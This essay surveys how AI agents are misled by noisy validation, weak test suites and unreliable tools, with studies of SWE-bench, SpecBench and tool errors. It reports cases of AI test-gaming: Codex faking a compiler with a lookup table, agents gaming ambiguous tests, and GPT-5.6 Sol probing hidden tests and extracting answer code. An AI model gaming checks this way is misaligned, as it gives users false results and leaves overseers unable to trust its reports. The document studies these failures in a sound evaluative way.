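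In *AIRA2* (2026), Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues investigated why longer searches on MLE-bench stopped helping. Agents in earlier systems wrote their own validation code and could divide the data differently for each candidate, so a weak candidate could win because it drew an easy split. In the new system, the program that runs the search divides the data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. It also does all the scoring and never shows the agents the answers.

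The researchers ran both versions on 30 competitions, with three runs of each. With self-reported scores, the agents placed, on average, above 56.8% of human entrants after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72 hours. With the fixed evaluation, they placed above 71.8% and then 76.0%. (The paper's text gives slightly smaller differences between the two versions than these averages imply, 13.0 and 18.4 points.) The agents benefited from the extra time only with the fixed evaluation, even though they trained on a fifth less data.

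Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise, not memorisation of the validation data, misled the earlier agents. Their best evidence is that choosing the final submission by the scores used during the search worked almost as well as choosing it by the untouched 10%. But the experiment doesn't separate chance from faulty code. Some evaluation programs that agents wrote for themselves had bugs that gave perfect scores to bad work, and central scoring removes both these false scores and the effect of lucky splits.

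A later study, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), supports the part of the explanation about splits. It compares ways of choosing among an agent's attempts. Independent attempts produced the best single candidates, but the agent designed a separate split in each attempt, so the scores were not directly comparable. Strict validation instructions slightly improved the chosen submissions but made the best available candidate worse.

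Choosing matters less when the candidates are nearly the same. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents trained other AI models and decided which version to submit. Claude Opus 5.5 tested its model six times on 56 tasks it had set aside, then submitted the version from training step 98 instead of the last one, from step 111. Claude Opus 5 submitted its last version and scored within noise of the others, so s in the formula was probably small.

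### How noise turns into bias

Averaging several runs reduces the noise from random seeds, but not the error that comes from a fixed set of validation questions. Suppose an agent is improving the written instructions for a language model and tests each version on the same 16 questions. A version that would answer 70% of all such questions correctly should get about 11 right on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 2, so another version of the same quality could easily get 14. If the model answers the same way each time, a rerun gives 14 again, and the agent would need different questions to find out that the score was lucky.

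Before the agent chooses a version, this error is ordinary noise, as likely to make a version look worse as better. But when the agent keeps the version with 14 correct answers, it keeps one that does better on these 16 questions than it would on others. To replace it, the next version has to get 15, either by being better in general or by fitting the same 16 questions even more closely. After many rounds the score is consistently too high, so the feedback misleads the agent, like the dieter's bathroom scale, even though the questions haven't changed.

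An agent can score well on a reused test even by guessing at random. Suppose a validation set has 100 yes-or-no questions, and an agent submits 100 sets of coin-flip answers and learns only the total score of each. It reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50, then takes a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question. Each set is now right on about 54% of the validation questions on average. The majority vote is right on about 79% of them, but on only 50% of new questions.

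Hu and Tang measured the effect in a less contrived loop. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions and kept the best if it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, final accuracy was 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on the 600. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

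Reported gains can be large even when there is no real progress. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from instructions that were already good, the reported gains over four runs with 16 questions averaged 12.5 points on question types and 14.1 on bank queries, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

### Why larger validation sets survive reuse

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found almost no overfitting. They gave Claude agents eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and let them run up to several hundred experiments per task against one validation set. The agents saw only the scores. Results on a separate held-out set closely followed the validation results throughout.

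The size of the validation sets probably explains most of the disagreement, since Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples where Hu and Tang used 16 to 256. A bound that Bertran and colleagues derive shows why size matters so much. They consider an agent that learns only whether each submission beat the best so far. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, the answers can come in about 14 million different patterns, so the agent can end up with at most 14 million different models. If N is the number of patterns, n the number of validation examples and δ the accepted risk that the bound fails, the gap between validation and true accuracy is at most

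√(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n).

For the seventh improvement, this comes to 4.7 percentage points with 5,000 examples. With 16 questions it comes to 83 points, which gives no protection.

On all eight tasks, agents limited to one-bit answers did as well on the held-out data as agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better. These results can't show that the restriction prevents overfitting in practice, because the agents with exact scores hardly overfit either.

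Bertran and colleagues produced overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. To detect overfitting, the researchers had a fresh agent rebuild each model without access to the validation data, from a description of at most 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The rebuilt models fell short in all 38 of those cases and in only 6 of the other 64.

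### What repetition and fresh data can fix

In the nanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, *Prime Agent* (2026) reports records verified by averaging over eight seeds. Averaging eight runs cuts the noise to about a third of that in a single run (1 ÷ √8) but takes eight times as much compute. Even so, changing the software around the agent had little effect on the final records compared with the remaining noise.

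Hu and Tang removed the average bias in the reported gain by scoring the starting instructions and those from round 19 on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the 16-question loop had already run. The typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but 5.7 points is still about as large as the usual gain.

Better reporting doesn't necessarily lead to better instructions. Hu and Tang tried drawing new selection questions every round in only one setting, with three runs, and it did not raise the final gain. Larger selection sets raised it on some tasks. Going from 16 to 256 questions increased the smallest model's real gain on the question-type task from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it made no reliable difference in mathematics, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

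Stricter rules for accepting a change had mixed results. *Regimes* (2026) describes an improvement loop that checked each change on held-out questions but accepted any gain above zero. One accepted change had corrected seven answers and spoiled six. The loop made real improvements at first, then kept accepting changes whose gains were due to chance, which left one run with a net gain of only 0.01. The researchers propose stopping when held-out gains no longer exceed the noise, but they have not tested this. Hu and Tang tested a demanding rule, a statistical test at the usual 5% level. On question types, the two models' real improvement was 7.4 and 12.3 points smaller under this rule than when any change that scored better was accepted. With so few questions, the test rejected most useful changes along with the lucky ones.

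## Coding agents whose changes pass the tests but are wrong

A coding agent's main feedback comes from a test suite, a set of small programs that run the software and compare its results with those the developers expect. The test results arrive within minutes and are nearly always the same on a second run, so delay and the chance variation that misled the research agents cause little trouble. But a suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to include, so a wrong change that gives the right results in those cases passes every time.

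Most measurements of this problem use SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change, or patch. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of the grading tests fail on the unrepaired code and must pass after the patch, while others already pass and must still do so. The agent never sees these tests, although it can run the ones already in the project. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

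### How a wrong change gets through

The simplest reason is that the tests omit a case. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which the agent had to change how Django passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. The test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

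Other tests check only that a symptom is gone. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from the mathematics library SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with whole-number coordinates crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers fixed the faulty check for imaginary numbers. An agent's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the crash but let imaginary coordinates through.

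A patch can also solve the reported problem and break something else. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited in their own repair. When Wang and colleagues ran every test file in each project, they found failures in 7.8% of the patches that had passed.

Finally, an agent can write code just to pass the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with tests they could see and rerun. One task was to write a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

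### The limit on retrying

Let p be the probability that an attempt is right and f the probability that the test accepts a wrong one. After a rejection the agent starts again with the same chances, so whenever the first pass comes, the probability that it is right is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f).

This general rule explains the earlier example, in which about half the accepted work was right, and it does not depend on the number of tries. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) is an earlier study of the same limit for imperfect checkers such as unit tests and AI judges. The table shows the share of accepted work that is right.

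| Chance that an attempt is right (p) | f = 1% | f = 10% | f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 77% |
| 20% | 96% | 71% | 45% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| 2% | 67% | 17% | 6% |

Accepted work is wrong more often on hard tasks, because passing the test multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by the same factor, 1/f, whatever the odds were before. If the test accepts f = 10% of wrong attempts, the odds improve tenfold. When p = 20% of attempts are right, the odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, so 71% of accepted attempts are right. When p = 2%, the odds rise from 1:49 to 10:49, so 17% are right. For 90% of accepted work to be right, the test may accept at most 2.8% of wrong attempts on the easier task and 0.23% on the harder one.

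More tries do raise the chance that an agent ends with correct work, because they raise the chance that some attempt passes the tests. The chance of ending with correct work within n tries is the share above times 1 − ((1 − p)(1 − f))^n. At p = 2% and f = 10%, this chance is 2% after one try, 16% after 20 and 17% after 100. With a perfect test, it would be 33% after 20 tries and 87% after 100.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, that p and f stay constant across tries, and that the test never rejects correct work. If the test rejects a share r of correct work, p(1 − r) replaces p in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. At p = 20%, f = 10% and r = 50%, the share of accepted work that is correct drops from 71% to 56%. If the test rejects all correct work, an agent that keeps trying until something passes will finish with wrong work.

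Agents also work on a mixture of easy and hard tasks, so a change that passes the tests on a late attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes early. Suppose a wrong change passes with probability f = 10%, and the chance p that an attempt is correct is 20% for half the tasks and 2% for the other half. Then 55% of the changes accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with only 32% of those accepted on the tenth, because most of the tasks still unfinished by then are hard. The number of attempts made before each pass is therefore worth recording.

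### When the agent learns from the test's messages

A coding agent rarely starts over after a failure. It reads the error message, which may show that the program returned 4 where the test expected 5, and edits the code. This can raise p, because the message often points to a real mistake. It can also raise f, because the agent learns what the test checks, and its wrong attempts become more likely to pass.

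Suppose the messages double p, the chance that an attempt is right, from 20% to 40%. If f, the chance that a wrong attempt passes the tests, stays at 10%, the share of accepted work that is right rises from 71% to 87%. If f rises to 50%, the share falls from 71% to 57%. Messages raise this share only if they multiply the odds of a right attempt, p/(1 − p), by more than they multiply f.

SpecBench was built to show this effect. Each visible test checks one feature, and the hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements. In the database task, for example, visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test does both in one query. One agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden tests, because the pieces didn't share information. Nearly all agents got close to full marks on the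 visible tests, regardless of how they scored on the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden scores tends to grow with the size of the program. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups they widened it. In the run that produced the lookup-table compiler, the agent had earlier written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever program had the better visible score, so it chose the lookup table.

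Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which suggests cheating. But when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many cases where the agent had tried and failed to make the parts work together. The gap is better read as a measure of false passes, whatever caused them. Hidden tests that combine features are also harder, so an agent that was not good enough would show a gap too.

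### How many passing patches are wrong

Wang and colleagues studied patches from three agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. A language model tried to write a test for each patch that would give different results on the agent's patch and the developers' patch. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not always an error, since the user's report may not specify the correct behaviour. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that this inflated the agents' scores by just over 6 points.

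Yu and colleagues used stronger tests on newer agents. They first had a model write tests for lines of code that a repair affects but the original suite never runs. Then they had it write plausible but wrong patches that could still pass, and added tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, the new tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 repaired the main case but missed others.

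Yu and colleagues found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks wrongly required details specific to the developers' patch, and they rewrote those tests. Even without those 53 tasks, 1,683 patches, or about 15%, fail the new tests.

Their figures also give a rough estimate of f. If every patch that survived the new tests was right, the top agent got 37.8% of all tasks wrong, and the original tests had accepted its wrong patches on 16.6% of all tasks. That makes f about 44%, far above the 10% used in the example. At that rate, if an agent retried a task with p = 20% until it passed, only 36% of its passing patches would be right. The estimate depends on the agent as well as the tests, because a capable agent's mistakes are often nearly right and so harder to catch.

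A newer model did not do better. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 tasks, and it passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. A second model then looked for an input on which Opus's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently. Only 58.2% of the tasks had a patch that passed the tests and for which the second model found no such input. About 32% of the passing patches therefore failed the second check. The paper gives this share as 26.8%, which is the difference in percentage points between the two scores.

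That figure is probably too high as a count of wrong patches, because the search counts any difference from the developers' patch. Wang and colleagues measured the same thing when they got 29.6%, and they could confirm errors in less than a third of those patches. The three results don't show that newer models produce more false passes than older ones, because the methods for finding them differ so much.

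### What maintainers would accept

Tests are meant to stand in for the judgement of a project's maintainers. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a direct comparison of the two. It hired four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches and either accept each one or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

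The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree or change their standards, so a raw acceptance rate would make the agents look worse than they are. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

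The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. However, a second measure supports the result. When METR counted a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the agents again scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

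Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code, and these are false passes in the strict sense. They rejected others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which no ordinary test would catch. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also had more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 improved mainly by producing fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was quality. GPT-5 had more trouble with quality than the Claude models.

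The agents had one attempt and never saw a comment, while human developers usually revise after a review. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. A maintainer can comment on things that tests miss, but each review takes a skilled person's time, so an agent that can run a test suite 60 times in an afternoon could not get a maintainer to read 60 versions of the same patch.

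### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked for the opposite problem, correct changes that fail the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. In 82 of these tasks (59.4%), faults in the tests or the description made the task extremely difficult or impossible. Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark.

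In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch need not have. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). Its tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't request. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a repair of three.

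An agent can pass a benchmark's tests because it saw the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around the version used in the task. OpenAI found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the tasks in training, so it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which also mentions an earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate.

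OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has larger tasks. Models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. An automatic review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Most of the faults were tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out requirements. The engineers also judged that 9.4% of all tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair, compared with 4.1% in the automatic review. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

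METR found less evidence that tests reject valid patches. When its maintainers reviewed patches that the tests had rejected, they found a valid one in only 1 of 27 issues. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely, and a task with a faulty test can still receive many wrong patches.

Audits of other benchmarks also differ on which error is more common. *Veritas* (2026) reports faults in the official checkers of six benchmarks, most of them too lenient. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the checkers for 6 of 66 tasks accepted output confirmed to be defective. One checker for a genetics task calculated precision only over the genes that belonged in the answer, so an agent could list any number of wrong genes without penalty. By contrast, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28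 faults in its own checkers, of which 24 rejected correct work and only 2 accepted wrong work. Part of the difference may be that false passes are harder to notice, because they leave no failure to investigate.

The same study found one sign of a bad test that an agent or its user could look for, which is that separate attempts give the same answer and all fail the test. Three models produced exactly the same currency figures, and all three disagreed with the reference answer, which included a scale factor that the task had never mentioned.

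### Exploiting the test

Over-strict tests may also encourage agents to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared three commercial coding agents on ordinary problems and on ambiguous ones, where the tests reject some solutions that the problem statement allows. All three gamed the tests on some ordinary problems, but they did it much more often on the ambiguous ones. An agent whose correct solution keeps failing can do little except cheat or guess what the test's author intended.

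METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much exploitation can distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It defines cheating as any gain from bugs in the test environment or from methods the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

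| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success, which raises the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

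### Better tests and better specifications

Writing more tests partly solves the problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes how this was done for SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks for training agents. Two AI models looked for patches that passed but were wrong, and confirmed each with a case that the patch handled incorrectly. The researchers turned these cases into 493 new tests on 143 tasks. They kept a test only if the developers' patch passed it, as did every other patch that the models had not marked as wrong. The models' labels also need checking. Two of the researchers each reviewed 15 patches marked as false passes, without seeing the models' verdicts, and one judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12.

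In SpecBench, giving agents visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, grew by 25 points in the compiler task, and hardly changed in several others. More tests help an agent that could do the work but didn't know it was needed, while an agent that can't do the work only gets more tests to fit its code to.

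A user could also have another model choose among several attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task from each of three models, whose average score was 76.1%. Choosing a passing attempt whenever there was one would have scored 84.4%. An AI judge choosing among the attempts scored 78.2%, achieving about a quarter of the possible gain. These scores come from the benchmark's own tests, so they count some wrong changes as correct.

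Ma and colleagues replaced tests with proof. For each task, they wrote a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the new code must do for every permitted input, so that a program could check whether the code met it. Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 95.1% of tasks with the specification and 85.0% without it. Some of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but the pass rate was 6.9 points higher with the specification than with that information alone. Nearly all the patches that passed the tests also came with a successful proof.

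A careful description in structured English raised the pass rate even further, to 97.8%, but only 80.0% of tasks passed the search for differences from the developers' patch. The comparison with formal specifications is imperfect because patches written from those specifications faced a proof check instead of that search. The formal specifications also drew on the developers' patch and the hidden tests, so they may settle details that the user's report left open, although the researchers screened out any specifications that gave away the repair.

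When Opus had to write the specification itself, it did no better than with no specification. Other models audited the specifications it wrote, and 56% passed. Most of those that failed described the functions they covered accurately but left out part of what the task required. An agent that overlooks a requirement in the report is likely to leave it out of both the code and the specification, and the proof then succeeds.

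A coding agent can already easily find out what its program will do by running it, but it lacks a full statement of what the program should do. More retries would not supply that statement, and neither would a better world model, which would only help the agent predict the program's behaviour.

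## Search and calculator tools that return wrong answers

Wrong answers from a search engine or calculator mislead an agent while it is still working, unlike a weak test, which misleads a coding agent about work it has already done. Each wrong answer can shape the agent's next step, and in some cases the agent would do better without the tool.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave language models a search tool and up to eight steps to answer a question. They varied only the tool's replies, keeping the prompt, available actions and step limit the same. The tool returned relevant pages in one condition, paragraphs from the wrong pages in another ("shuffled" retrieval), and no evidence in a third.

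The no-evidence condition is the key control because it measures the agent's score when it has only its own knowledge. The researchers needed that score to judge whether the agent should have used the tool at all, since comparing good replies with bad ones shows only that bad replies do damage. They measured it inside the same loop, so a difference in prompts can't explain the result.

The tests used two sets of questions based on Wikipedia. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one page. Their F1 score measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. In FEVER, the agent judges whether a claim is true. In a smaller test, an agent solved school mathematics problems with a calculator whose whole-number results were off by about 10%, and repeating a sum gave the same wrong result. The scores for FEVER and the calculator test are the percentage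 of correct answers.

| Task and model | Good replies | No evidence | Wrong replies | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 27% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 7% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 61% |
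| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

In every row, wrong replies were worse than none. The last column follows from the other three. Suppose the tool works throughout some runs and fails throughout the rest. Using it then pays only if the share of runs in which it works exceeds

(no evidence − wrong replies) ÷ (good replies − wrong replies).

GPT-4o would need a tool that works about 79% of the time (49.9 ÷ 63.0) to break even. A model that answers more questions unaided needs a more reliable tool. Llama-3.1-8B could answer almost none of the HotpotQA questions unaided, so even a search engine that usually fails would help it.

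The result held even when the search engine always found the right pages. Qwen2.5-7B's score with good replies rose to 54.9, while its score with shuffled replies stayed at 4.8. Less obviously irrelevant pages also hurt the score. When the search returned only misleading pages on the same topic, the score was 9.5, still well below 22.3.

Some of the loss may come from agents that never give an answer. Under shuffled retrieval, GPT-4o used 7.81 of its eight steps on average, and a run that ends without an answer presumably scores zero. The FEVER scores of 11.0 and 3.1 are also far below random guessing, which would get at least a third right because a claim has at most three possible verdicts. An agent that finds nothing may fall back on memory, while one that keeps getting irrelevant pages may keep searching. Forcing a final answer would distinguish failing to finish from believing something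 false.

### Anchoring and collapse

Zhang and colleagues describe two patterns of failure. With Qwen2.5-7B, a wrong reply to the first search alone caused a large share of the damage, a pattern they call anchoring. GPT-4o handled one wrong reply much better, but its performance collapsed when the wrong replies continued. They don't claim to have found the mechanisms behind these patterns.

The anchoring result fits poorly with another of their findings. Qwen scored 39.1 when its first search returned a misleading page and later searches worked normally, only 5.7 points below its score when every reply was good. The two tests use different scoring, which may explain part of the conflict. Still, the recovery suggests that retrying can overcome a wrong reply as long as the later ones are right.

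Runs in which Qwen expressed more uncertainty after its first search were more likely to fail. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes something similar to anchoring in newer models. When a lead proved weak, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching along the same line. The comparison draws on cases where GPT-5.5 did better, so it doesn't show how common this behavior is.

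### Why rejecting bad evidence isn't enough

Zhang and colleagues tested two fixes on HotpotQA with 30%, 50% or 70% of the tool's replies wrong. Warning the agent that its tool might be unreliable raised F1 by 2.9 to 5.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.4 to 4.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The other fix was to run every search twice and pass on the result only if the two replies were similar enough. Otherwise the agent received a message that the search had found nothing. This raised Qwen's score by 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered Llama's by 1.7 to 4.8.

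The double search let no wrong replies through, but it threw away many good ones. If half of all replies are wrong and the two searches fail independently, both replies are good only 25% of the time. The filter accepted 23% of replies at that error rate, so it discarded more than half of the good ones. Like any repeated test, it would also miss an error that occurs every time, such as the calculator's.

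After rejecting a reply, the agent can rely only on what it already knew. Qwen could answer 73 of the 300 questions from memory. When half the replies were wrong, the double search raised its success rate on those 73 by 20.5 percentage points and made no reliable difference on the other 227 (−2.6 points). Zhang and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the results did not consistently meet the significance threshold they had set in advance.

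Writing a short plan before starting did not protect Qwen from wrong tool replies. With a plan, it scored 47.8 when the replies were good, 16.5 when it had no evidence and 0.2 when the replies were wrong. A plan can list what to look up without including an expected answer, which leaves the agent with nothing to compare the reply to.

### Do newer models do better?

The models in that experiment date from 2024, and most are small. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer or larger models with web search, a second AI model that summarised documents, and a tool that ran code. They changed only the part of each tool's reply that was relevant to the answer. When the errors were plausible, the agents repeated the false content in their final answers 68.0% of the time for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for code.

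GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 were also tested on 90 search questions. When the false answer appeared in the search results, the four models gave it in 49% to 59% of runs. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they gave the false answer in 33% to 40% of runs. Agents that reached the turn limit had to give a final answer, so running out of steps can't explain these errors. The margins of error are too wide to rank the four models, and all three companies that make them have since released newer models.

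In *The Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026), placing a single false article at the top of the search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the agent could run unlimited searches. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%.

Yang and colleagues found that models often noticed the problem. Two Qwen reasoning models gave the code tool's wrong number as their answer in many runs. Their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of those runs, and the correct value in 73% and 64%, but they almost never warned the user. This is another case of the knowing-doing gap, though the instruction to use the tool may have contributed. Six models adopted wrong numbers 40.2% of the time when the tool returned them, and 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers.

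### Repeating a call that has just failed

An agent can also mishandle feedback that is correct. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that had just made a faulty tool call and received an accurate error message. All six were more likely to write that exact call after seeing it fail than before the attempt. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

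His explanation is that language models tend to copy text already in their context, and the record of a failed attempt contains the full text of the call. To test this, he replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. The effect was still 83% as large, so most of it came from the call's presence in the record. Rewriting the error message, even to name the right argument, made almost no difference.

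He then let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 office tasks, with different ways of handling failed calls.

| Handling of a failed call | Failures that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
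| Keep both and block exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition. The model always chose its most likely next words, so when it saw the same text as before, it usually made the same call. Blocking exact repeats stopped the loops, but the model solved no more tasks. In one run it kept its faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it. Telling the model not to repeat itself didn't reliably reduce repetition but did raise the number of tasks solved, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

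The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, and Gumaan declines to predict whether it disappears at larger sizes. Larger models do still repeat calls, however. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) found that when models chose one search at a time, Gemini 3 Flash made the same call at least twice in 45.5% of tasks built from HotpotQA questions, and GPT-5 mini did so in 39.5%. When the models planned all the steps first and replanned only after a failure, the figures fell to 5.9% and 6.3%. GPT-4.1 mini rarely repeated a call either way, so size alone doesn't explain the repetition.

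Planning barely changed accuracy on those tasks, but it raised Gemini's accuracy from 69.1% to 84.5% on one set of database questions. Planning helps on the database questions because the tools make it clear when a call has failed, whereas the wrong replies in Zhang and colleagues' experiment looked like successes.

Repeating a call can also do harm when the first one seemed to fail but actually worked. For example, a payment request that times out may already have gone through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes software that checks whether an action took effect before allowing a retry.

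### Checking replies against a prediction

An agent with a good model of its tools could predict each reply and become suspicious when the real one differed. Suppose its own answer is right with probability a and the tool's with probability t, independently. When the two disagree, the odds that the tool is right and the agent wrong, against the reverse, are

t(1 − a) : a(1 − t).

When an agent and its tool disagree, the agent should trust the tool only if the tool is more likely to be right. Suppose the agent believes its calculator is right 99% of the time. If they disagree on a hard sum that the agent gets right half the time, the odds favour the calculator by 99 to 1. But if they disagree on an easy sum that the agent gets right 99.9% of the time, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the calculator is wrong. The agent could check for a broken calculator by trying a few easy sums before relying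 on it for a hard one.

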